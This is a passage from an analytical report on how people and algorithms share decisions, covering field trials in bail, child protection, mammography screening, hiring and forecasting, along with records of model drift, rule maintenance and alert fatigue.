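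Estimating how the system would do alone is harder. Cases where the judge and the system agree do not affect the comparison. When the system would have required bail and the judge did not, the arrestee's later behaviour shows which was right. The right decision is unknown only when the judge required bail and the system would not have. Researchers can calculate the difference in performance twice, assuming first that the system was right in all of these cases and then that it was wrong in all of them. The true difference must lie between the two results. If the system does worse than the judge even under the first assumption, the judge was better.

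### A points formula in a Wisconsin court

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, which uses a rule-based system. A fixed points formula uses an arrestee's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing court, of committing any new crime and of committing a new violent crime. A second formula, which reflects how much risk the county will tolerate, turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

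The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, and the judge saw the formula's recommendation in a random half of them. The judge disagreed with the formula in 30 percent of cases without the recommendation and about 25 percent with it, but seeing it did not make the judge's decisions more accurate.

The formula alone did worse than the judge, mainly because it was harsher. In the half of the cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, the formula would have required cash bail from 195 people to whom the judge gave a signature bond. It would have given a signature bond to only 89 people from whom the judge required cash bail. About 5 percent of all arrestees went on to commit a violent crime. If that rate held among the 195, the formula would have been right in roughly 10 of those cases and wrong in 185. Even if it was right in all 89 of the other cases, it would have made 86 more errors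 than the judge in 943 cases.

This calculation is rough, but the full analysis supports the same conclusion for violent crime. For missed court dates and new crimes in general, which are more common, the formula clearly led to more unnecessary bail, but it is less certain that the formula was worse overall.

The result also depends on how much each kind of error matters. When only 5 percent of people commit a violent crime, a judge who never required bail would be right 95 percent of the time, so a harsh formula looks bad if all errors count equally. If a missed violent crime counts more than about three times as much as an unnecessary bail requirement, the analysis no longer shows that the judge was better, though it doesn't show that the formula was better at any weighting the researchers tried. But a county can make its formula more lenient, and that version might have compared better.

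The researchers also gave Llama 3, a language model from 2024, the facts the formula uses and told it to act as a judge. Like the formula, it required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. Newer models are much more capable, but with the same inputs they would still lack whatever the judge learned at the hearing.

These interim data cover about 40 percent of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them mainly to illustrate their method. Grimon and Mills point out that the data also come from only one judge.

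Other judges have responded more strongly to recommendations. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright attributes this to recommendations changing the risk to the judge of making a given decision, presumably because a judge who followed official advice would be blamed less if the person committed a crime.

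### Risk scores in child protection

In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate, and they choose about 30 percent. In the trial, they saw a score from 1 to 20 for each child, based on a trained model's prediction of whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The model uses the family's history with the agency but not the new allegation, because the text of the call never reaches the state servers that produce the score.

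The trial ran for 17 months and included 4,681 children. Families were randomly assigned to have their scores shown to the team or hidden from it, and the data on the children's later outcomes came from statewide hospital records. Injury admissions were 21 percent lower when teams could see the scores, at about 0.13 per child compared with about 0.17.

That fall narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.068). The main result is a fall of 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046) in an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment. The researchers had registered the six measures in advance but not the index, which makes the result somewhat less secure, though all six measures moved in the same direction. For 11 percent of the children assigned to the tool, workers tried to open the score but found it temporarily unavailable. These children provide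 a useful accidental check, and they did no better than the control group.

Surprisingly, teams with the tool did not investigate high-scoring children more often or investigate more families overall, but they made better choices about whom to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent without the tool. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also seem to have come to less harm afterwards.

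The teams' notes suggest how this may have happened. When teams had the score, they were more likely to mention siblings and custody, and to use words such as "new" and "prior" that distinguish current events from history. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together a family's past and let them concentrate on the new allegation. Nearly all the benefit came from complicated referrals, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean a visit would help. The agency had already investigated 30 percent of the children with the highest score within the previous year.

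To estimate how the tool would have done alone, the researchers supposed that the agency investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. This would have left out some children whom workers did investigate, and the researchers assumed that leaving them out would have done no harm, which favours the tool. For the children the tool would have added, they tried a range of possible benefits from a visit. Under realistic assumptions, workers with the tool still did slightly better than the tool alone, but the difference was within the margin of error. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence of augmentation and makes synergy plausible.

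The comparison also put the tool at a disadvantage, because it had to rank calls without data on what the caller had said. An agency could now have a language model read the call notes, and the trial can't show how much workers would add to such a system.

Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. Teams with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. The trial included only about 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain. Relying on the scores alone would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did on their own.

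Supervisors in Northampton County seem to have used a risk score more directly. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals, in which supervisors received a score alongside the usual records. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

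The difference may arise because the two groups were making different decisions. The Colorado teams were choosing which calls to investigate, and the content of a call often matters more to that choice than the family's past. The Northampton supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny, and a summary of long-term risk may be more useful for that.

The benefits are also hard to compare. In Colorado they appeared in hospital records, but new reports to the agency did not fall significantly. In Northampton, the fall in reports could partly reflect the extra foster placements, since children in foster care no longer live with the people who might have been reported. Neither trial tested how workers respond to wrong scores, which occurred in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

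### Who should handle which case

An algorithm can also decide who works on a case and leave the decision on the case to a person. Peru's environmental enforcement agency tried this in 2023 with its sanction cases against companies. Managers normally assign these cases to legal analysts. The agency replaced some managers' lists with lists from an optimisation program designed to finish as many cases as possible in the time available, given their complexity and legal deadlines. The agency set the program's goals and parameters, so the program was closer to a rule-based system than to a trained model.

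Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, compared 56 analysts who received the program's lists with 39 whose managers chose their cases. The analysts with lists from managers finished 44 percent of their cases by the end of the year, compared with 38 percent for those with the program's lists. After adjustment for differences between analysts and cases, the gap was 5 percentage points. The paper describes this as a drop from 40.4 percent, but that figure is the average for both groups. The evidence is not especially strong, because a test that reshuffled the analysts between the groups gave a *p*-value of 0.07, and the gap is not significant without the adjustments.

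The likely reason is that managers matched difficult cases to experienced staff. The cases they gave to experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than those they gave to others. Under the program, the difference was 3 points and could have been due to chance. The lost productivity was concentrated in the complex cases.

Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the managers' advantage to knowledge that the agency's data didn't capture, such as who writes well or stays reliable under time pressure. But the pattern they measured concerns years of experience, which the agency had on file. A better program could have used those records, at least for existing staff, though the agency had not yet hired 34 of the analysts when it ran the program. Some of the managers' advantage may therefore have come from a gap in the program's design rather than from knowledge missing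 from the data. The managers also had an easier job than usual, because the experiment left them responsible for fewer than half of the analysts.

The program also suggested a completion date for each case, and the agency showed the dates for a random selection of cases. Among cases assigned by managers, those with a date shown were about 5 percentage points more likely to finish on time than those without one on the same analyst's list. Showing dates had no detectable effect on cases assigned by the program, but this difference between manager-assigned and program-assigned cases could be due to chance.

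Ferreira and Cermeño León also cite a 2025 study by Bachas and colleagues in Senegal, which compared tax audits chosen by inspectors with audits chosen by a transparent risk formula. They take it as further evidence that performance can suffer when an agency removes discretion from officials who know things its data leave out. An agency might still reasonably accept somewhat worse results because a published formula would give taxpayers a clearer explanation of why they face an audit. Ferreira and Cermeño León add that in other programmes, including cash transfers, limiting officials' discretion can help by reducing favouritism and leakage.

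### Mammograms with one reader or two

Breast screening has produced some of the largest trials. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In Sweden's MASAI trial, an AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and scans scoring 10 went to two. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. A person read every scan, but the system automated the choice between one reader and two.

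*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports the final results for about 106,000 women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, gives the detection and workload figures.

| | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
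| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported group needed 44 percent fewer readings, which implies that only about one scan in eight got a second reader. Cancers found between screenings matter because they include those that the previous screening missed, and they tend to be more aggressive. The AI-supported group had 82 of these cancers, compared with 93 in the other group.

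ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes this as a 12 percent reduction. But the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers had set out to show that AI support would not increase these cancers by more than 20 percent, and they succeeded. The increase in cancers found at screening is much more secure.

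Following the women for two years reduces the selective-labels problem, because many missed cancers cause symptoms in that time, but it doesn't remove it entirely. Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI-supported group and 355 in the other group, although two random groups of this size should have started with nearly the same number. The other group therefore probably still had dozens of undiagnosed cancers after two years. Later screenings will find some of them. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those earlier would only have led to unnecessary treatment.

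The trial compared one or two radiologists using AI with two radiologists working without it, so it can't show how much the radiologists added to the AI. Another trial in the review, ScreenTrustCAD, tested the AI both alone and with one radiologist on the same scans. The AI alone found 2 percent fewer cancers than two radiologists, and the AI with one radiologist found 4 percent more. The radiologist may have helped find more cancers, but the confidence intervals for the two results overlap.

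A Spanish trial with 31,301 women, which the Institut national du cancer summarises, went further and excluded low-risk scans from human reading, so the decision on those scans was fully automated. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, this meant radiologists did not have to read two-thirds of the scans. Detection rose by 15 percent, and so did the number of women called back for more tests.

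Benefits offices can't copy the Swedish arrangement directly. It saved labour because two readers had previously checked every scan, whereas most claims have only one caseworker. To save labour on routine claims, an office would have to have the caseworker spend less time on each or leave some to the model alone.

### Why people added more than in the laboratory

Workers' private information probably explains much of the more favourable result in Colorado, where only they knew about the new allegation. Most laboratory experiments leave such information out. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score's narrow design helped, because workers knew what it left out and therefore what they had to contribute. A model with more data might be more accurate but leave people less sure when to disagree with it.

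The workers had also practised before the trial on examples in which the score alone was a poor guide. During meetings, they heard the full account of the call before anyone looked up the score. Forming a view first also helped participants in the apartment-price experiments. Working in teams may have helped too, since some disparities fell more when larger teams used the tool, although team size was not randomly assigned.

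Another difference is that a laboratory participant only has to give the right answer, while a child-protection worker also has to consider what the law allows and whether a visit would do any good. Even if a model predicted foster care perfectly, following it could send investigators back to families they had visited the month before. The workers therefore had an advantage partly because the model predicted foster care rather than the benefit of a visit. Developers could try to predict that benefit instead, but they would need data on similar families with and without a visit.

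None of this explains why the formula did not help the judge in Dane County. Perhaps the judge had already considered the same criminal record, so the recommendation added little. Other agencies may also not do as well as the one in Colorado, because agencies that train their staff and invite researchers to evaluate them are probably better run than most.

### Judges and managers who overrule the system

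People with extra information don't necessarily use it well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. Researchers can't observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, a problem known as selective labels. To deal with this, the study used the fact that some judges release more people than others. If judges receive similar cases, lenient judges release some people whom stricter judges would have detained, and researchers can observe how those people behave.

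Angelova and colleagues found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent outperformed the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The judge in Dane County may have been like this minority, or the formula there may have been easier to outperform.

Pressure from voters doesn't seem to improve judges' use of algorithms. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and rates of misconduct before trial hardly changed.

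Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found similar evidence in hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work but let managers make exceptions. An earlier version of the paper reports that employees stayed about 15 percent longer after the companies introduced the test. But managers who made more exceptions ended up with worse hires than managers with similar applicants who made fewer. If exceptions mostly reflected managers' private information about applicants, they should have led to better hires. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken.

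Employers care about more than length of stay, and a manager might reasonably choose a more capable applicant who is likely to leave sooner. Even so, the results resemble those from the laboratory and show augmentation without synergy. The companies did better with the test than they had with managers' judgement alone, but they would probably have done even better if managers had made fewer exceptions.

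A minority of judges do override well, so an agency might want to reserve the power to override for staff who have shown they can use it. But an office would need to establish the right answer for about 150 of a caseworker's disputed overrides to tell whether she is right 60 percent of the time or guessing. At ten overrides a month, that would take more than a year, and the office might have replaced the model by then.

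## Records of deployed systems when circumstances change

Field trials usually test one version of a system for a year or two. Agencies and companies often use a system for much longer, while laws, products and patients change. Records of that longer use are the main evidence on flexibility. Cause and effect are harder to establish from these records than from trials, because changes such as a pandemic are not randomly assigned, but the records include events that experimenters would not have planned or been allowed to cause.

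### How each system changes

Suppose the legislature makes short staffing a good reason to quit, starting on 1 March. In a rule-based system, a programmer adds a box to the form and a line to the program, and checks that no other line conflicts with it. From that date, the program pays the care worker if she ticks the new box.

The model's developers have no past claims decided under the new law, so they have to wait for adjudicators to decide some. They could *recalibrate* the model, which means adjusting its scores without changing its weights, but that would move staffing complaints up or down together with every other claim that had the same score. To treat staffing complaints differently, they need to *retrain* the model, which changes the weights. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, advises developers to find the precise cause of a problem before choosing a remedy, and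 to repeat all the original tests after any change.

Adjudicators need only a memo, which they can apply even when a claimant describes short staffing without using the expected words. But some may interpret the memo differently or forget it, and the office won't know unless it samples their decisions.

A mixed system can use the quickest method first. The office could add a temporary rule that sends every claim mentioning staffing to an adjudicator, then retrain the model once it has enough decisions to learn from. The same kind of rule would handle the forced resignations as soon as someone identified the employer.

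### Half the rules every year

The best-known maintenance record for a rule-based system comes from XCON, originally called R1, which checked orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Customers chose from a wide range of components, and some orders included incompatible parts or left out essential ones. Before XCON, technical editors caught these mistakes by hand, which had become a bottleneck.

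In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit, who worked at Digital, describes the company's efforts to maintain R1, a system of about 750 rules that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University delivered in 1980. Digital's maintenance team was mostly engineers with no background in AI, and nobody on the team knew the programming language. They needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could take over. Digital later created a training programme with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of such a system.

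By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). That is around 12 rules every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and Digital was writing a successor in a new language designed for easier maintenance.

A benefits agency with 3,600 requirements should expect somewhat less work than XCON needed, because benefit law probably changes more slowly than a computer catalogue. But XCON was not an isolated case. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, report that some of AT&T's telephone equipment changed almost as fast. They found it hardest that developers couldn't control the timing. If the company launched a product before the developers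 had updated the system, nobody could use the system to order it.

Some of XCON's cost came from the way its developers wrote the rules. The product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain, so Digital divided the rules into modules and let people specialise. AT&T's engineers instead wrote facts about each product in a descriptive language, and the software flagged contradictions, often before anyone ran the system. Product experts could read these descriptions with a little help. Wright and colleagues say this design made updates easier, but they base this on their own experience, not a measured comparison.

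Rules still need people to revise them. Security teams use rules to search computer logs for signs of an attack. In *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, Long and Evans (2026) traced the histories of 6,859 such rules in two public collections. People had revised the detection logic of about 56 percent of them at least once. The median time to a first revision was 61 days in one collection and 147 in the other. For roughly a quarter to a third of the rules, revisions alternated between catching more attacks and raising fewer false alarms, without reaching a stable form.

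That last figure is approximate because a language model, with some human checking, inferred the purpose of each edit. Public collections also leave out changes that companies make privately. Some of the 44 percent of rules with no revisions to their logic may still be right, while others may have been neglected.

How well a rule-based system adapts depends on experts noticing when its rules need editing. XCON ended manual checking of individual orders but created permanent work for people with scarcer skills, who had to keep its rules up to date.

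### A risk model during the pandemic

A trained model can become less useful even if nobody changes it. The US Veterans Health Administration uses one to estimate each patient's chance of dying or being hospitalized within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied a version trained on 2016 data to more than five million veterans a year and flagged the tenth with the highest scores. Of the patients flagged in 2016, 18.3 percent went on to die or enter hospital, compared with 14.3 percent of those flagged in 2020. That drop meant about 18,000 more false alarms, and there had been no significant decline before the pandemic.

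It is less clear that the model had become worse at ranking patients. The share of patients who died or entered hospital fell from 3.8 to 3.0 percent, possibly because people stayed away from hospitals, while the system kept flagging one patient in ten. Flagging a fixed share of patients produces more false alarms when there are fewer cases to find. Based on the published figures, the model flagged about 48 percent of the patients who died or entered hospital in both years. Had that share been identical, the proportion of correct flags would still have dropped to about 14.4 percent, so the lower number of cases explains nearly all of the decline.

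Recalibration usually keeps patients ranked in the same order, so the same tenth would still have been at the top. Retraining might not have helped much either if the ranking was about as good as before. A shorter list would have reduced the false alarms but missed more of the patients who needed attention.

The health service could easily have overlooked the change. One of its quality measures, the share of high-risk patients who receive a palliative care visit, stayed between 2.6 and 2.9 percent from 2018 to 2020. But among the high-risk patients who received a visit, the share who were false alarms rose from 61 to 69 percent.

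Other records suggest that deterioration is common but do not establish how common. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found it in 91 percent of 128 combinations of model and dataset, and warns against reading this as the share of medical tools that will get worse. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems in one large healthcare organisation, which did not change the models during that time. The probabilities they produced became less accurate after launch, and this was more closely associated with changes in hospital routines, such as missing or late data, than with changes in the patients. Four systems are too few to establish a general pattern. Still, a hospital can count missing inputs the same day, while it may take months to learn whether predictions were right.

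Staff can also notice problems before outcomes are known. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Nurses had reported too many alerts, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. They knew that the alerts were disrupting their work, but not necessarily that the alerts were wrong, since many patients were much sicker than usual.

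Software can also detect some changes in circumstances. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes a monitoring system that checked for changes in the incoming data at seven Toronto hospitals without needing patient outcomes. Updating the model whenever the monitor detected a shift significantly improved the model's performance during the pandemic. A system can therefore sometimes adapt without a person in each decision, but it needs correct answers to learn from, which benefits offices rarely have.

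### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally tested whether people notice when a model's output is wrong. From August 2016, workers on the county's child-abuse hotline saw a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to have a family investigated. The score came from models that used administrative records to predict foster-care placements and further calls about the same child. If the placement score was 18 or higher, a worker who didn't want an investigation needed a supervisor's approval.

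Some of the database queries behind the score wrongly returned zeros, so parts of a family's history could be left out of the calculation. After the county discovered the fault, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers had seen with the scores they should have seen. Most were the same or close, but enough differed for the comparison to be informative.

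Workers often recognized scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15 but the correct score was higher, they sent almost 60 percent of cases for investigation, compared with around 30 percent of other cases in that range. These extra investigations seem to have been justified, since more than half of them led the county to open a case for the family, compared with 15 percent of the others.

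The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. Workers sent investigators 66 percent of all cases flagged for supervisor approval, but only 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. A later and longer analysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, counted just 41 mistaken flags. With so few cases, the margin of error on the 57 percent is about 15 points either way, so the difference could easily be chance. The analysis also found hints that a mistaken flag made an investigation more likely than in a similar case without one, and that these investigations less often led to services. Workers may have resisted wrong flags more than right ones and still have been swayed by them.

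The errors were not random. The researchers could partly predict an error's size from the features of the case, so families whose scores were too low may have differed from other families with the same displayed score. This makes it hard to say exactly how much the workers corrected, but it doesn't explain away the main finding, because workers who simply followed the displayed score would have treated both groups alike.

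Besides the score, the workers had the allegation itself, which they heard or read and the models didn't use. They could also open the administrative records, where the family's history was still correct. These records weren't strictly private information, since the system was supposed to have the same facts, but they worked as a backup because the fault had damaged the summary and not the records behind it. Many of the workers had learned to read those records before the score existed. It is unknown whether people hired later would do as well, so a county that wants this protection may have to keep training staff to work without the score.

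A fully automated system would have acted on the zeros. An alarm for missing data might not have helped, because a zero looks like valid data, but an alarm for a sudden increase in zeros could have. Workers overrode the results in individual cases without finding the fault, which continued. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have spotted the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but they might equally have trusted the display and stopped opening the records. Counting how often workers investigated low-scoring families could have given the county an earlier warning.

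The workers also kept the score from widening a racial gap in investigations. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that if the county had investigated only the cases with the highest displayed scores, at the same overall rate, it would have investigated 66 percent of cases involving Black children and 51 percent of the others, a gap of 15 points. Workers with the tool investigated 62 and 53 percent, a gap of 9 points, which was the same as before the county introduced the tool.

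### When overrides lose money

Shops and manufacturers have tested overrides on a larger scale and with outcomes that are easier to count, and the results are less favourable to human judgement. In a field experiment in the automotive industry, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied how profits changed when merchants could override a data-driven tool. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Kesavan and Kushwaha concluded that organisations should reconsider how much power they give managers to override such tools. The effect varied between product groups, however, and other research on pricing and stock control has also found that overrides can hurt overall results while helping in particular cases.

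Some helpful overrides serve goals that the algorithm ignores. In a study by Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), store managers who could change automated stock orders considered the cost of handling goods in the shop and the extra sales from well-filled shelves. If the algorithm is designed only to minimize stock, such an override will look like a mistake by that measure even when it earns the shop money.

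In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies whose planners could adjust a computer's figure. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments helped less often than downward ones, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

This is probably because planners make large changes when they know something specific. A planner who hears that a supermarket will run a promotion next month has good reason to raise a forecast from 1,000 boxes to 1,500. A planner who raises it from 1,000 to 1,030 is probably reacting to last week's sales, which the computer's forecast already reflects. Such a small change can't improve the forecast much even when it's right, and making hundreds of them takes time.

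The improvement comes from the planners' information, not the size of their changes, so telling them to make only large changes wouldn't help. A benefits decision has no size in this sense, since the office either pays or doesn't. But the office could ask anyone who overrides the model to name the fact that the model lacked. "Inspectors visited the home last month" is a good answer, but "The score seems low" names no such fact and is equivalent to a planner adding 30 boxes.

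### Cars that ask and cars that need watching

A sales planner has days to think about an override, but a driver may have only seconds. People are involved in automated driving in two very different ways. Some driverless taxis can contact remote staff when they meet something they can't interpret, such as a blocked road. A worker looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a way round, while the car does the driving. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, these are real queries, because the answer affects where the car goes. In a driver-supervised car, the automation steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. She receives no queries, and until she takes over she is doing little more than trivial monitoring.

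Remote help works only if the car detects that it needs help. If it misreads a row of traffic cones with high confidence, it won't request help. Systems that refer cases to a person based on confidence have the same weakness. A supervising driver could catch the error, but only if she is still paying attention after hours in which nothing has gone wrong. The driver in Uber's fatal test-car crash in 2018 was not paying attention.

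The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, reported in 2024 that it had little evidence that supervised driving automation prevents crashes. This doesn't show that remote help is better. Driverless taxis have different sensors and keep to areas that their operators have approved, so even a large difference in crash rates would be weak evidence about the effect of remote staff.

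### Recruiters who choose when to look

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, decide for themselves when to use its AI. They search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, a model has suggested 100 candidates before the recruiter starts searching, and the recruiter can ignore them. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months. They divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so a ratio below 1 means that men were selected at a higher rate.

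| How the list came about | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The model's top suggestions, with no recruiter | 0.699 |
| Recruiter ignored the suggestions and searched manually | 0.813 |
| Recruiter looked at the suggestions and also searched manually | 0.854 |

The mix gave the most balanced lists. But recruiters decided for each job whether to look at the suggestions, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed to fill, so the last two rows cover different jobs.

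Most of the apparent benefit of mixing could come from the choice of jobs. The model's own lists had a ratio of 0.710 for the jobs where recruiters looked at the suggestions and 0.699 for all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 for the jobs where they didn't. The two groups of jobs therefore differed by about 0.03 before recruiters had done anything, while the mix beat manual search by only 0.04 (the paper gives 0.063, which doesn't match its own averages).

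The comparison between recruiters and the model is more reliable because both can be assessed on the same jobs. Where recruiters looked at the suggestions, their final lists had a ratio of 0.854, against 0.710 for the model's top suggestions. The candidates they picked from the model's list were more balanced than its top suggestions (0.791), and those they found in later searches were more balanced still (0.876). Perhaps a list full of men prompted some recruiters to look for women, but nobody recorded their reasons. The study also doesn't show that the recruiters' lists were better in other ways, because Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired.

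In 2021, before the study, Jobindex also removed names and photographs from its search results so that they wouldn't influence recruiters. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the model may have learned its bias from older data, from when recruiters could still see both. If so, the change affected recruiters at once but left the bias in the model, which nobody retrained during the 27 months.

### Learning from corrections

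Retraining on people's decisions can therefore preserve their past mistakes, but it is also how mixed systems usually adapt. Each time a reviewer overrides the model, the office can save the claim, the model's answer and the reviewer's. Developers add these to the training data, retrain the model, test the new version and release it. After training on a few hundred corrected claims from staff whom the employer forced to resign, the model could learn to stop denying such claims.

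The model can learn this only if its inputs include the employer's name. Reviewers often override because of something that isn't in the file, and a model trained on those corrections may learn the wrong pattern or nothing at all. If an adjudicator pays the care worker after a telephone call about the inspectors' visit, the training data will contain only a ticked box, a short comment and a payment. The model may then learn to associate short comments with payment. As reviewers use more information from outside the file, their decisions become more valuable to claimants, but a model can learn less from copying them.

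Reviewers' mistakes matter more when they share them. If ten adjudicators each wrongly deny a different tenth of the valid claims from people who quit over short staffing, nine in ten training examples will still show payment, and the model will probably learn to pay. If all ten believe that short staffing is never a good reason to quit, every example will show a denial. The retrained model will agree with them more often, so overrides will fall, and a manager who measures the model's errors by overrides will think it has improved.

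*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) explores a more selective approach, using the consistency of experts' past decisions to guide what the model learns from them. Its test on real data also used calls to a child-abuse hotline. The approach should filter out the quirks of individual workers, but it offers much less protection against a mistake they all make, since that mistake is perfectly consistent.

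Corrections also come only from the cases that people see. Jobindex trained its model on feedback from candidates recruiters had contacted, so it had none from those they had overlooked. In a benefits office that refers only uncertain claims to reviewers, they will never correct a confident error. Wisconsin's agency had a related problem, because many of its recent examples were holds that the model had helped to lift.

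Even good reviewers make many wrong corrections. If the errors of the office's reviewers and model were independent, the two would disagree on 718 uncertain claims, and the model would be right on 259 of them. So 36 percent of the corrections would train the model on a wrong answer.

The office could ask a senior adjudicator to settle those 718 claims before anyone retrains the model. That would remove most of the false corrections, but not the roughly 100 claims where the reviewer and the model made the same mistake. To find those, the office would have to check some of the decisions where the two agreed.

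## Records of repeated checking: medical alerts and approvals for AI agents

Somebody has to read many correct decisions to find the mistakes that a reviewer and a model share. Doctors have done similar work for decades, because hospital software warns them about drug combinations that are mostly safe. People who use AI agents now do it too, when an agent asks permission for one harmless step after another. Doctors override most of these warnings and users approve most of these requests, and the records give some idea of how often they are right to do so.

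### How a drug-interaction alert fires

The hospital version is a rule-based system with a table of drug pairs that can interact, each with a severity level. When a doctor orders a drug, the program checks the table for interactions with every other drug on the patient's list. If it finds one, it shows a warning, and the doctor either changes the prescription or overrides the warning, sometimes giving a reason. A patient on ten drugs has 45 pairs, so warnings add up quickly.

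Simple versions of these rules check little besides the names of the drugs, so the warning appears even if the patient has taken both for years or the doctor has already arranged blood tests. At one large teaching hospital, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, a single combination of two kinds of blood thinner produced half of the 38,409 alerts that the software classed as very severe. The software also checked for overlapping drugs over too long a period, so some of those patients were probably just switching from one blood thinner to the other.

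*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to respond less carefully to warnings after seeing many that don't matter. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding alerts can become a habit, so that clinicians dismiss true warnings along with false ones.

### Justified overrides and missed warnings

Doctors override about 80 percent of drug-interaction alerts, according to a pooled estimate by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55 to 96 percent. Doctors are right to override useless warnings, so these rates don't show carelessness.

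*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides. In most of them, pharmacists or doctors later judged whether the overrides were justified. Typical reasons for overriding an alert were that the doctor would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drugs before. The share of drug-interaction overrides judged to be justified ranged from 0 to 95 percent.

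Part of that range must come from differences in how reviewers judged the overrides. At the teaching hospital with the blood thinners, doctors overrode 88 percent of very severe alerts, and pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2 percent of the overrides they reviewed. *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) reports a nearly identical override rate of 87 percent for high-priority alerts, but its chart reviewers judged only 0.5 percent of the overrides appropriate. The pharmacists were deciding whether to change a particular patient's treatment. The chart reviewers probably applied a stricter standard, which a doctor could fail even if the patient was in little danger.

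Still, some overrides are clearly missed warnings. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary-care prescribers who overrode most often, and found about a third inappropriate. The most common danger among these was a sharp fall in blood pressure. One intensive-care study in the review by Poly and colleagues found 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. This gap suggests that the ratings of appropriateness identified a real difference in risk, though it may partly reflect sicker patients.

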